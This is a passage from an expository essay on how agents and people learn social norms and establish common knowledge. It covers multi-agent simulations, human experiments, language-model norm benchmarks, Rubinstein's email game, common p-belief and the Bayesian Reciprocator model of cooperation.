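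A quarter of the way through, the newcomer had learned 25% of the real norms, and 47% of the rules it believed in were real. By the end, it had learned 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. These averages imply that it ended up believing in about 13 rules, of which four were real. When only one norm was in force, it still picked up about nine false ones.

Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, as in the 10-point example. Others described the environment. Because the agents cleaned the river regularly, it rarely became very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that a norm forbade moving when more than 55% of it was polluted. The newcomer also missed a real norm, which required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and the newcomer often took these failures as a sign that there was no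 norm. After 300 steps, its average belief in the obligation was only 0.4.

The norms benefited the group. When the experienced agents followed all five, the total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried out, whereas the fields dried out rapidly without the norms. Cleaning the river helped most. The ban on eating apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because the apples that agents gave up cancelled out the later gain.

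The second experiment tested whether norms survive when the population changes. Two agents filled each of the three roles, and three of the six knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a replacement with almost no belief in any norm took over its role. The prohibition against eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group could lose all of its obligations even when they lived for 600.

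One reason is that an obligation applies only to a particular role, so a young cleaner has just one other cleaner to learn from. Sampling probably made this worse, because the agents drew a new set of norms every 10 steps and abandoned any obligation that was not in it. Suppose an agent assigns an obligation a probability of 0.8 and needs 20 steps to fulfil it. The obligation is in both draws with probability 0.64, so the agent complies less often than it would if its compliance matched its belief. Each successor then sees less compliance and learns a weaker belief than the agent before it.

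In the third experiment, three learners started without established norms and tried some out by sampling. The researchers measured agreement by comparing the ordinary average of the learners' beliefs with the geometric mean, which one low value pulls down much further. For beliefs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.60 but the geometric mean is only 0.20. For the leading norms, the ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric mean then jumped, indicating that the last doubtful learners had come to accept them. The learners had reached a shared set of norms without punishment or communication.

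### Compliance that confirms itself

Many of the norms that emerged in the third experiment had no useful function. This is unsurprising, because each agent learns from the others' compliance as if they already knew the norm.

Suppose two dividers, A and B, take turns and watch each other. Both have a violation cost of 4 and start with a belief of 0.05 in the even-split norm, which neither wants. A happens to draw the norm while sampling and splits evenly. B assumes that A knows the norm, so B's belief rises to 0.45. B now draws the norm almost half the time, and when it splits evenly as a result, A's belief also rises to 0.45. After one more even split from each, both beliefs stand at 0.93. Only A's first even split was independent, because the later ones resulted from beliefs that earlier splits had raised.

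The process can also die out, because every 8/2 split lowers the other agent's belief. With these numbers, B's odds on the norm grow on average if A's belief is above about 0.39, because A then splits evenly often enough, and shrink if it is below. A single even split is enough to raise a belief from 0.05 past this tipping point. Thresholding agents would be safer, since they would not comply with a norm they thought improbable, but a group of them could not discover a useful norm by trying it.

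An observer who knew how A and B influenced each other would count only the first even split. Likewise, if ten dividers split evenly, and each after the first did so only because the previous one had, their choices amount to one observation. An observer who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 15 ten times instead of once.

Norms differ from most other facts, however, because believing in one can make it true. Once A and B are confident that people split evenly, they do split evenly, so their beliefs are correct by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's definition. But they would be wrong to conclude that the other approves of splitting evenly. In Bicchieri's terms, they would have accurate empirical expectations but false normative ones.

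Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a group in which most people privately reject a norm but believe that the others accept it. Dawes's landlords, who thought others were less willing than they were to rent to unmarried couples, may be an example. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan warn that some norms are harmful, citing Cristina Bicchieri and Yoshitaka Fukui's 1999 work on the persistence of unpopular norms. They attribute the useless norms in their own simulations to the agents' built-in dislike of violations, and expect that agents would end up with better norms if they chose more strategically which ones to follow. They add that norms with no function of their own may help to stabilise a system of norms.

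Pluralistic ignorance is a serious problem for an observer trying to learn what its partner considers fair. A divider in such a group splits evenly every time, so the observer concludes that the divider values even splits. This conclusion predicts the divider's behaviour well until the divider can choose in private or learns what the others really think. If the divider's belief in the norm then falls below 0.75, it switches to 8/2, which gives evidence to everyone who sees it.

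Self-anchoring does not protect the observer, because its own norm may have come from the group it is judging. If it learned to split evenly by watching these dividers and then uses that norm as a prior for judging them, it counts the same evidence twice. The norm is independent evidence only if the observer formed it elsewhere.

To detect an unwanted norm, the observer needs evidence other than public compliance, such as private choices or the earlier test in which the stakes rise. Sanctions show that someone is prepared to enforce the norm, but they are less reliable evidence that the person approves of it. On some accounts, people punish partly to signal support for a norm, which they can do without approving of it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments to study how agents learn norms separately from why they comply.

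### How people infer and form norms

Experiments suggest that people, too, treat norms as shared by everyone in a situation. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) asked 200 people in the United States to judge two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table instead of returning it, and Casey, who has been watching, may or may not object. In the other, someone drops a piece of paper in the street. Participants rated how likely it was that a norm existed and that each character wanted a particular outcome.

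People thought the norm less likely after seeing the violation, then more likely again if the onlooker objected. They used the onlooker's objection as evidence about a rule that applied to someone else. The same reasoning would help an observer in the 10-point game. An 8/2 split on its own suggests that the group has no norm of even splits. If a bystander protests, the norm becomes more plausible, and the divider appears to have broken it.

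The researchers compared three theories of how people think norms work. In the first, a norm affects both what people want and, separately, what they do. In the second, it affects only what they do, and in the third, it affects what they do only by changing what they want. Participants' ratings of wants and actions supported the first theory. The first theory also best predicted their inferences in the littering story, but the other two did better in the tray story. Models that left out either norms or desires did worse in both stories.

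The study gives weaker support to the idea that people see norms as shared. Every model that included a norm applied it to both characters, and none gave each character a private rule. The norms were also familiar, and many participants were certain of them before anyone had acted, so seeing the characters comply could do little to strengthen their belief.

To study whether people also coordinate as if they shared a norm, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, put pairs of people at opposite ends of a grid five squares long and three wide. Each player had to reach the other end, and both earned a bonus only if they arrived at the same moment. They could not pass each other on the same row, so at least one of them had to leave the middle row and come back.

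The researchers compared two models of how players choose their rows. A best-response player predicts its partner's next move from past rounds and picks whatever works best against it. Suppose player 1 has just taken the middle row and player 2 the top. If each expects the other to repeat its move, player 1 does equally well in the middle or bottom row, and player 2 in the top or bottom. If both choose at random between their two options, they repeat the successful arrangement only a quarter of the time and collide on the bottom row a quarter of the time. A norm-learning player instead infers which rule the pair is following, adds a preference for that rule to its own reward, and sticks with it.

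People behaved more like norm learners than best responders. In the 23 pairs that scored in more than half of the 20 rounds, players changed rows in 14% of rounds, close to the norm-learning model and far below the best-response model. They collided more often than norm learners but less often than best responders, which would fit people who learn a norm imperfectly. But the comparison depends on how the best-response model breaks ties. A best responder that repeated its last choice whenever two rows were equally good would also settle into a stable pattern, and Ho and colleagues note that future studies need to rule out this explanation.

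In a second experiment, 42 pairs played ten rounds on one layout and ten on another, and their habits carried over to the new layout. The researchers tested which kinds of rule could explain this. The best explanation was a mixture that gave 79% of the weight to rules about the player's position relative to the goal, 21% to rules about position relative to the entrances, and none to rules about position relative to the partner. The players seem to have learned something like "pass above the goal", which they could apply without estimating again what their partner was thinking.

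Both players always earned the same bonus in these games, so there was no conflict over fairness. *People balance joint reward, fairness and complexity to develop social norms* covers games where such a conflict can arise. Its model treats forming a norm as joint planning, in which each player simulates how the two would decide together over many rounds. In three versions of a two-player game, the model captured how participants traded off total reward, fairness and the rule's complexity.

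A variant of the 10-point game shows why these aims can conflict. Suppose two players can either split 5/5 every round or take turns receiving 8 points while the other receives 4. Taking turns is fair over time and gives each player an average of 6 points a round, but the players have to remember whose turn it is. An observer who saw only one round of turn-taking would mistake a fair partner for a greedy one.

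### Language models in unfamiliar communities

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can learn a community's norms from its behaviour. In both, the norms are arbitrary, so models cannot recall them from training. Every established member of the community follows or faces the same norm, so the shared-norm assumption is true by design, and a newcomer that made it could learn from every member's conduct.

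*NormGym* has 50 hidden norms in a grid world with settings such as a café or a clothing shop. Twelve restrict where agents may go, 11 govern how or when they may move, 16 concern queues and 11 concern who may use a shared resource. A newcomer spends 200 steps among the other agents, and a red X marks anyone who breaks the norm. The newcomer must then use what it believes about the norm to complete new tasks without breaking it. The table shows how often it succeeded.

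| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The smaller open models all scored 4% or less. The human figure covers 25 of the norms and counts only the best performance on each, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but not how well people usually do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when given the norm, so most of its failures come from not having learned it.

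The models learned less from others' violations than from their own, and hardly anything from watching others comply. Some of this difference is reasonable, because an agent that stays out of a forbidden zone may have had no reason to go there, which makes its compliance weak evidence of the norm.

GPT-5.6 Sol ignored much stronger evidence. It believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups, but it saw 173 moves in which others came close without a penalty. Every violation in this environment brings an immediate public sanction, so an observer who knew this could have rejected the belief after the first such move.

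Memory may have contributed to the failure. The models kept a permanent record of observed violations, but kept everything else for only 10 steps. The 173 moves took place over 56 steps, so about 30 would have been visible at a time, which should still have been enough to change the model's conclusion.

The researchers fine-tuned a small model to choose permissible actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permissible. Its success rate on norms it had not trained on rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching others. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own violations.

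In *Reading the Room*, the newcomer is a small language model that discusses difficult exam questions with two other models. The 48 possible norms are writing rules, such as including a particular symbol or starting with an invented word. If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." The newcomer could not learn the norms from a record of past discussions alone, even when the researchers used a frontier model, so they added modules that rewrite its messages to fit the norm.

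One of these is the theory-of-mind module introduced earlier. It first compares the newcomer's messages with those of the established members. It then forms the newcomer's own guess at the norm, estimates what the other members believe, and combines the two. The researchers did not test the module with any of the last three steps removed, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

They tested two additions on six of the norms. The basic module followed the norm 20.0% of the time. The rate was 21.1% with second-order inference, in which the module also estimates what the others think of the newcomer, and 20.9% when the module was asked how confident it was in its beliefs. Both additions together gave 20.5%. With six norms and one run of each, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

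The result is consistent with the idea that an agent loses little by skipping nested beliefs, at least when the norm is shared. Both established members knew the norm and enforced it, so second-order inference had no disagreement or misunderstanding to detect. With second-order inference, the module needed seven language model calls per update instead of five.

A simpler module, which infers a rule from examples of correct behaviour and then applies it, scored only 2.1% on the same six norms. Reasoning about minds may not explain the 17.9-point gap, because the theory-of-mind module also made more calls and could compare the newcomer's messages with the others'. In the main experiments, the most successful module overall rewrote the newcomer's messages to resemble those of the established members, without inferring a rule.

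Copying fails when members have personal habits as well as a shared norm. The researchers gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, and the modules copied these along with the norm. In one case, the theory-of-mind module correctly worked out that messages had to include a lightning symbol, but it also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish". The researchers then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the others long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy unnecessary actions less when copying has a downside, but the models did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used in the modules, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

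Part of the problem may be that the theory-of-mind module pools the others' messages without labelling who wrote them. A norm differs from a habit in that everyone follows it. If one member always uses a star and the other never does, yet the two keep answering each other, the star cannot be a requirement. This pattern would be hard to detect without knowing who wrote each message.

Clearer sanctions may also help. In *NormGym*, the red X appears at the moment of the violation. The researchers gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had previously followed perfectly. It never mistook the habit for the norm and still succeeded every time on six of the eight. However, the model had found these norms easy. A reply of "No response." also gives a newcomer much less information than the red X, because it does not reveal which part of the message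 was wrong.

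## What happens when common knowledge is incomplete

In the simulations and benchmarks of norm learning, every established member of the group knew the norm, so a newcomer could safely assume that it was shared. Two strangers can rarely assume this safely. Each may know a rule and be fairly sure that the other knows it, without the rule being common knowledge. The harm this does depends on how they learned of the rule and on what an agent loses by following it alone.

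### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, described a game in which a tiny gap in common knowledge rules out cooperation. A version of it, with payoffs chosen for illustration, fits the observer and divider's joint task. On half of all days, a rule calls for both of them to contribute. If both contribute on such a day, each gains 3 points. An agent that contributes alone loses 4, and one that opts out gets 0. On the other days, an agent that contributes always loses 4.

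Only the observer learns whether the rule applies. If it does, the observer's computer automatically emails the divider's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. The observer's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of going missing, and the exchange stops when one does. Each agent sees how many messages its own computer sent, then decides whether to comply. The argument against complying builds up from the shortest exchanges:

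1. When the rule does not apply, the observer knows this and opts out.
2. A divider that has received nothing considers two possibilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* explains. Either the rule does not apply, which has probability 0.5, or it applies and the message went missing, which has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The chance that the rule applies is therefore 0.05/0.55, or 0.09, and the divider opts out.
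3. An observer that has sent a message and received no confirmation also considers two possibilities. Its own message may have gone missing (probability 0.1), or the message arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that its own message went missing is 0.1/0.19, which equals 1/1.9, or about 0.53. In that case the divider opts out, by step 2. Even if the divider would comply in the other case, the observer can expect no more than 0.47 × 3 − 0.53 × 4 = −0.7 from complying, so it opts out.
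4. A divider that has sent a confirmation and heard nothing back makes the same calculation about its own message, and it opts out because of step 3.

The same reasoning applies however long the exchange lasts. After 20 messages, both agents know that the rule applies, both know that the other knows, and so on for many more levels, but they still opt out.

A more reliable network does not help. If messages are lost with probability ε, an agent that receives no reply assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to its own message having been lost, which is always more than one half. Even with a loss rate of one in a thousand, complying is still worth at most −0.5. Morris (2000) showed in *Faulty Communication* that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

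### How much shared belief is enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a way to measure how close a group is to common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if each member of the group gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p to all of them doing so, and so on without end. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

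Agents can establish common p-belief without working through each level of beliefs about beliefs. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. If a p-evident event occurs and makes everyone believe with probability at least p that the rule applies, it is common p-belief that the rule applies. An agent only has to consider how likely each agent is to notice the event when it happens.

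Suppose that an agent that complies alone now loses 2 instead of 4. If it expects its partner to comply with probability q, it gains 3q − 2(1 − q) on average by complying, which is at least zero when q is 0.4 or more. Common p-belief with p = 0.4 is therefore enough to make cooperation possible. If both agents comply whenever they are at least 40% sure that the public event has happened, an agent that is this sure has at least a 40% chance of finding a partner that complies too. Cooperation is still not guaranteed, because two agents that expect each other to opt out will both do so.

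The emails never get the agents above p = 0.47. When the observer's first message arrives, the divider is certain that it has arrived, but an observer that gets no confirmation gives this a probability of only 0.47. Longer exchanges do not raise this figure. Whatever number of messages the agents agree to treat as enough, an agent that has just reached that number and heard nothing since gives a probability of 0.47 that its partner has reached it too.

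If an agent loses 4 by complying alone, it needs p to be at least 4/7, or 0.57, so cooperation unravels. If it loses only 2, it needs p to be at least 0.4, and both agents can comply as soon as the first message arrives. An observer without a confirmation then expects 0.47 × 3 − 0.53 × 2, or about 0.4, from complying. Rubinstein's result is therefore compatible with Monderer and Samet's. His players can have many levels of mutual knowledge while their common belief stays below one half, and Monderer and Samet's measure shows when that is too low to support cooperation.

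The confirmations cause the problem. Suppose the observer's computer sends a single message and the divider cannot reply. The observer expects no reply, so they learn nothing from silence and stay 90% sure that the message arrived. Complying then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.3, even with the larger loss of 4.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* shows that cooperation also returns when a third party informs both agents, provided that messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a mediator sends each agent a separate message that has a 10% chance of getting lost. An agent that receives its message is 90% sure that the other has received one too. The table compares the three arrangements when joint compliance has a payoff of 3.

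| How the agents learn of the rule | Highest common p-belief | Highest cost of complying alone at which both can comply |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic confirmations back and forth | 0.47 | 2.7 |
| One message with no possible reply | 0.90 | 27 |
| Separate messages from a mediator | 0.90 | 27 |

According to *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited*, an agent cannot reliably establish common belief by checking one chain of beliefs at a time (what it believes, what it believes the other believes, and so on). In some situations, every such chain holds with a probability of at least 0.99 almost all the time, yet the fact never becomes common p-belief, even for p = 0.51. Many confident estimates of a partner's beliefs are therefore a poor substitute for one event that both agents noticed.

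### What people infer from public events

Julian De Freitas, Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker argued in a 2019 article that people treat common knowledge differently from knowledge they merely share. Their evidence included studies based on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch large prey only together, but each can catch small prey alone. Participants imagined being one of the hunters, unable to talk to the other. They were more likely to go for the large prey if a public smoke signal had revealed it than if the hunters had learned of it through a series of one-way messages.

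People could make these choices without reasoning about each other's knowledge. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) point out that corals release their eggs and sperm together by the light of the full moon, and a public signal might likewise trigger human cooperation directly. They therefore asked people what the characters in a story knew.

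In the first study, 60 people each read three stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, a car crashes in front of their shared garden. In the public version, they are watering the garden together when the car crashes. In the asymmetrical version, only Edward is outside, and Sally's roommate phones her to say that Edward saw a crash. Sally then knows that Edward knows about the crash, but Edward doesn't know that she does. In the reciprocal version, the roommate also tells Edward about the call.

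Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs. In the crash story, the simplest belief was that a crash had happened. Another was that Sally knew he was aware of it, which the researchers count as two levels of nesting, and others had four and six levels. Across the three stories, ratings in the public versions averaged 87.7 for the event itself, 76.2 for two levels, 74.1 for four and 72.5 for six. Participants were less certain about nested beliefs, but deeper nesting reduced their certainty only slightly. When the event was not public, they gave much lower ratings to the nested beliefs that the story did not justify.

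The researchers also presented a thought with 18 levels of nesting, too long for anyone to follow, and asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with. One believed Edward and Sally both knew, however many more levels anyone added. Another believed they did not, and the third saw no way to tell. After the public event, 63.3% agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% in the asymmetrical version.

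The second study used animations instead of stories, in case the wording had caused the difficulty. Its 57 participants watched two security guards in a library where someone spills coffee. When the guards saw the spill and each other, 89.5% of participants endorsed the 18-level thought, compared with 17.5% when the guards saw the spill from separate aisles and could not see each other.

People also erred toward assuming too much common knowledge. When the guards stood in separate aisles, neither had grounds for any belief about what the other knew, but the average ratings for such beliefs ranged from 30.2 to 35.5. De Freitas and Pinker made a similar mistake when they designed the studies. Until Huang noticed the error, they assumed that asymmetrical information justified two levels of nesting.

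These are small studies of fictional characters, and no participant had to act on their answers. A participant might have chosen the first commentator because the position sounded like "they obviously both know", without having any view about 18 levels. But answers differed greatly between public and private events with both stories and animations, so people evidently distinguish the two.

This tendency to assume too much could even help in the email game. After several confirmations, two people who wrongly assume that the rule is common knowledge will both comply and gain 3 points each, while two perfect reasoners get nothing. If only one person makes this mistake, that person complies alone and loses 4 points.

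### Machines that use common knowledge

Designers can build common knowledge into artificial agents. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that two agents who can see each other, and who know how far each can see, can work out part of what the other observes. Everything that both can see is then common knowledge between them. A third agent that watches from outside their range of vision shares none of this common knowledge.

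Their algorithm makes decisions in three stages. It first divides the agents into pairs using only what all the agents commonly know. Each pair then either chooses a joint action, based on what its two members commonly know, or lets each member choose separately. Members who choose separately can use everything they individually see. Every agent runs the same calculation separately and gets the same result, so they don't need to exchange messages.

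Agents that choose at random can also stay coordinated if they share a random seed, a number from which each computer generates the same sequence of "random" choices. Two agents with the same seed always agree when choosing between two equally good plans, but they would agree only half the time if each tossed its own coin.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that their method outperformed two leading algorithms at controlling units in the video game StarCraft II. They also tested it with noisy observations in a simpler game, where each agent could only form beliefs about what the group commonly knew. Performance declined gradually as the noise increased, unlike in the email game, where any rate of message loss destroys cooperation if an agent loses by complying alone. But their agents all pursued the same reward and could exchange anything during training, including the seed, an opportunity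 that strangers don't have.

In zero-shot coordination, agents trained separately have to cooperate the first time they meet. The usual version assumes that the task itself is common knowledge. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) objected that this is unrealistic, for instance when rescue robots from different manufacturers arrive at an earthquake with different sensors. In their version, each agent sees its own distorted copy of the task, and only the range of possible tasks and the way the distortions arise are common knowledge.

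In an invented example, two agents earn points only if they pull the same lever. Lever A pays 7, and both know it. One of levers B and C pays 9 and the other pays 5, and each agent independently has an 80% chance of correctly identifying the better one. If both trust their own readings, they both choose the better lever with probability 0.64 and both choose the worse one with probability 0.04, so they earn 0.64 × 9 + 0.04 × 5 = 5.96 on average. They would earn more by both pulling lever A, even though both believe that another lever pays more.

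Anwar and colleagues solved the problem by defining a larger task that is common knowledge. The true task becomes a hidden part of the larger one, and each agent's distorted copy becomes a private observation. Existing training methods then apply. In one of their methods, the agents failed to learn good strategies unless the researchers began without distortion and increased it gradually. The approach allows agents to disagree about the task, but they still have to agree on which tasks are possible and how their information might be wrong.

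### Language models and epistemic Schelling points

A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. What seems obvious depends on what the players know about each other. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to test whether language models can tell private from shared knowledge.

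Two copies of a model each received a profession and the same list of four words, and they won if they chose the same word. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon chose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The researchers varied whether each player knew the other's profession and told both players who knew what. For each condition, they worked out in advance which word a rational pair should choose.

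| What the players know | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | Near 100% | Under 50% |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | scalpel | Near 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | Struggled unless prompted to consider the other player's knowledge | About 10–30% with that prompt, close to zero without it |

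The percentages show how often both players chose the expected word. Two players choosing at random would do so one time in 16, or about 6%. The study covered 14 models and ten pairs of professions, with three versions of the prompt in each condition, making 1,260 games in all.

When only the tailor knew both professions, most failures occurred because the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", although the surgeon had no reason to think of tailoring. When neither knew both, at least one player usually chose a word from its own profession. This resembles the projection described earlier, except that the players attributed their own knowledge, rather than their preferences, to the partner. In many other games, a model correctly described what both players knew but still chose the wrong word.

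Some of these failures depend on what the researchers counted as correct. Two players who know each other's professions and both say "scalpel" have won the game, but the researchers left such matches out of the figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the study, also generated the word lists and classified the errors, so the lists may have suited its own word associations. The researchers did not test people or pair different models with each other. The results are good evidence that many smaller models confuse private and shared knowledge, but weaker evidence about how the strongest models of 2026 compare with people.

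Playing against a copy of itself also gives a model an advantage it would lose with an unfamiliar partner. If both copies default to the same word for the same arbitrary reason, they will match without modeling each other's knowledge.

### When agents start from different priors

Even if it is common knowledge that two agents see the same evidence, they can reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. The essay *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* uses the term "prior selection problem" for the task of getting separately built agents to start with the same beliefs. Game theorists usually assume that players have a common prior about each other's private information, but developers who work independently have no reason to build agents that share one.

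The essay illustrates the danger with an example in which one agent demands resources from another and threatens serious harm if it refuses. The target does not know whether the threatener has really committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 3 by giving in and 10 if it suffers the harm. It should then give in only if it thinks the probability of a real commitment is above 0.3. Suppose also that the threatener believes the target's estimate is 0.5, so it expects the threat to work and commits to it. If the estimate is actually 0.2, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which leaves both worse off. With a common prior this could not happen, because the threatener would know in advance whether the target would give in.

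Self-anchoring agents with different norms always start with different priors. Suppose the observer would split evenly with probability 0.8 and the divider with probability 0.3, and both have an anchor strength of 4. They watch a third agent split evenly once in six choices. The observer then estimates the third agent's fairness rate at 0.42, and the divider estimates it at 0.22. If each assumes the other reached the same estimate, each is wrong about the other's estimate by 0.20. More shared evidence would narrow the gap, but strangers have to act before they have much of it.

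The observer and the divider may still disagree after telling each other their estimates. Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents with a common prior cannot have different estimates of an event's probability if those estimates are common knowledge. *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1993) showed that if the estimates are only common p-belief, they can differ by at most 1 − p, or 0.1 when p = 0.9. This is half the limit that Monderer and Samet had found. Without a common prior, these limits do not apply, so the observer and the divider could announce estimates of 0.42 and 0.22, understand exactly why they differ, and keep them.

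Developers could avoid the problem by agreeing on how their agents should set priors when the stakes are high. If the observer and the divider both began such cases with an expected fairness rate of 0.5 and an anchor strength of 2, each would independently estimate the third agent's fairness rate as (1 + 1)/(2 + 6) = 0.25. The essay suggests a more general method, in which developers agree on a measure of how well an estimate fits the evidence both agents have seen, and the agents adopt the best-fitting estimate. Averaging the agents' reported estimates would be less safe, because the target of a threat would gain by claiming that a real commitment is unlikely.

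One reader replied to the essay that these difficulties arise only when agents do not know who their partner is, because developers who could coordinate fully would make their agents compatible. Another answered that agents can know a good deal about a partner and still fail to coordinate. Both points are fair, but the disagreement matters little for strangers, who know almost nothing about each other.

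### Which signals justify the assumption

A signal that often fails can still justify treating a rule as common knowledge if it fails for everyone at once. Suppose a loudspeaker announces the rule but works only half the time. An agent that hears the announcement can be almost certain that everyone else in the room heard it too. Separate emails that each arrive 90% of the time are more reliable, but an agent that receives one can be only 90% sure that any particular other agent did too.

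This difference grows with the size of the group. If complying is worthwhile only when all ten other members comply, and each independently has a 90% chance of having received the message, the probability that all of them received it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That is below the 0.4 required with the earlier payoffs of 3 and −2, so a member that has received the message should opt out, whereas a loudspeaker announcement would still be enough for it to comply.

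Agents must also take the signal to mean the same thing. Suppose the divider has an 80% chance of noticing a sign that says "share fairly" and, having noticed it, a 90% chance of reading it as a call for even splits. An observer who reads the sign that way should be only 72% sure that the divider does too. A visible penalty for an uneven split, like the red X in *NormGym*, can make the meaning clearer.

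Without a public announcement, people can still build a common understanding through many separate conversations, but the outcome depends heavily on how they interpret silence. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, simulated a population in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to establish one of several competing ideas, such as which slang term is current. The speaker may never learn how the listener responded. When speakers treated a missing response as rejection, and responses often went missing, the whole population tended to settle on the same idea. When they treated a missing response as acceptance and there were many ideas to choose from, agreement collapsed, because agents came to believe that others accepted ideas they had never adopted. Interpreting silence pessimistically prevents coordination in the email game,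 but it helped here because it stopped speakers from assuming agreement too soon.

Inferring whether a divider accepts a fairness rule requires less common knowledge than cooperation does. The divider only has to know the rule and believe that the observer knows it too. Suppose a divider that accepts the rule splits evenly nine times in ten when both conditions hold and three times in ten otherwise, while one that rejects the rule always splits evenly three times in ten. If the conditions certainly hold, an 8/2 split is 7 times as likely to come from a divider that rejects the rule as from one that accepts it (0.7 against 0.1). If there is a 90% chance that they hold, the ratio falls to about 4.4, and at 50% it is only 1.75. An observer that assumes common knowledge when the chance is only 50% therefore treats weak evidence as strong. It would learn more from one split made after a public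 reminder of the rule than from several made without one.

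## Acting on the estimate: cooperation, conflicting norms and exploitation

An observer estimates its partner's norm to decide whether to cooperate in the joint task. Even an accurate estimate may not be enough, because the two agents may favour different fair outcomes, and some partners act fairly only while it benefits them.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that cooperates with partners it believes to be like itself. In a game for two, this Bayesian Reciprocator has the utility

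U = R_own + b · R_partner,

where R_own and R_partner are the two players' payoffs and b is the probability it assigns to its partner having this same utility function. When b is 1, it values both payoffs equally. When b is 0, it cares only about its own.

Suppose a player can either keep 1 point or give it up so that the other player gets 3. A reciprocator gives if 3b > 1, so b, the probability it assigns to the other player also being a reciprocator, must be above one third. It starts with b = 0.5 and divides the remaining probability equally among the other types it might meet. In the main simulations, these were a selfish type that values only its own payoff and an altruistic type that always values both players' payoffs equally.

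The following steps show how a reciprocator called Bob would learn about Alice if players carried out their intended action 95% of the time:

1. Bob starts by giving probability 0.5 to Alice being a reciprocator, 0.25 to selfish and 0.25 to altruistic.
2. If Alice gives, the probability that she is a reciprocator rises to 0.66. Most of the rest goes to her being an altruist, who would also have given.
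3. If Alice keeps her point, the probability falls to 0.09, because only a selfish player would have done this on purpose. Bob then keeps his own point on his turn.
4. If Bob had kept his point first, the same choice by Alice would mean something else. A reciprocator would now think Bob selfish and refuse to give, so Alice's refusal raises the probability that she is a reciprocator from 0.5 to 0.66. If she gives anyway, she is probably an altruist.

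In the last step, Bob has to know what Alice believes about him. The agent avoids nested reasoning by working out what an outsider would believe after seeing the events that both players saw, and assuming that both players hold those beliefs. In a larger group, it needs a separate set of beliefs for each combination of players who witnessed the same events. If any combination of ten players might have witnessed an event, the agent could need up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) sets of beliefs.

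The Bayesian Reciprocator therefore has all three parts of the observer's inference. It uses itself as a starting hypothesis about its partner, updates by Bayes' rule and treats shared observations as common knowledge. Unlike the earlier examples, it estimates its partner's type rather than a fairness rate.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in evolutionary simulations, where players tend to copy the types that earn the most. In one set of simulations, the costs, benefits and number of options changed with every interaction. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair played at least three rounds. With fewer rounds, selfish players won. With nine rounds, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions went wrong.

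The reciprocator agent also played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against well-known strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and win-stay-lose-shift, which changes its move after a bad result. These cooperative strategies broke down when the error rate passed 10%, but the reciprocator still beat all its rivals at error rates of 20–30%. The same version of the agent did well whether players moved together or in turn, whereas the best conventional strategy depended on the order of moves. Unconditional defection won when games were very short or errors very frequent.

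The reciprocator copes well with errors because its response to a defection depends on what it already believes. In the example above, one unexplained refusal reduces b from 0.5 to 0.09, which ends cooperation. If b had already reached 0.95, with the rest split equally between the other types, the same refusal would reduce it only to 0.66 and Bob would keep giving. A second refusal would bring it down to about 0.1.

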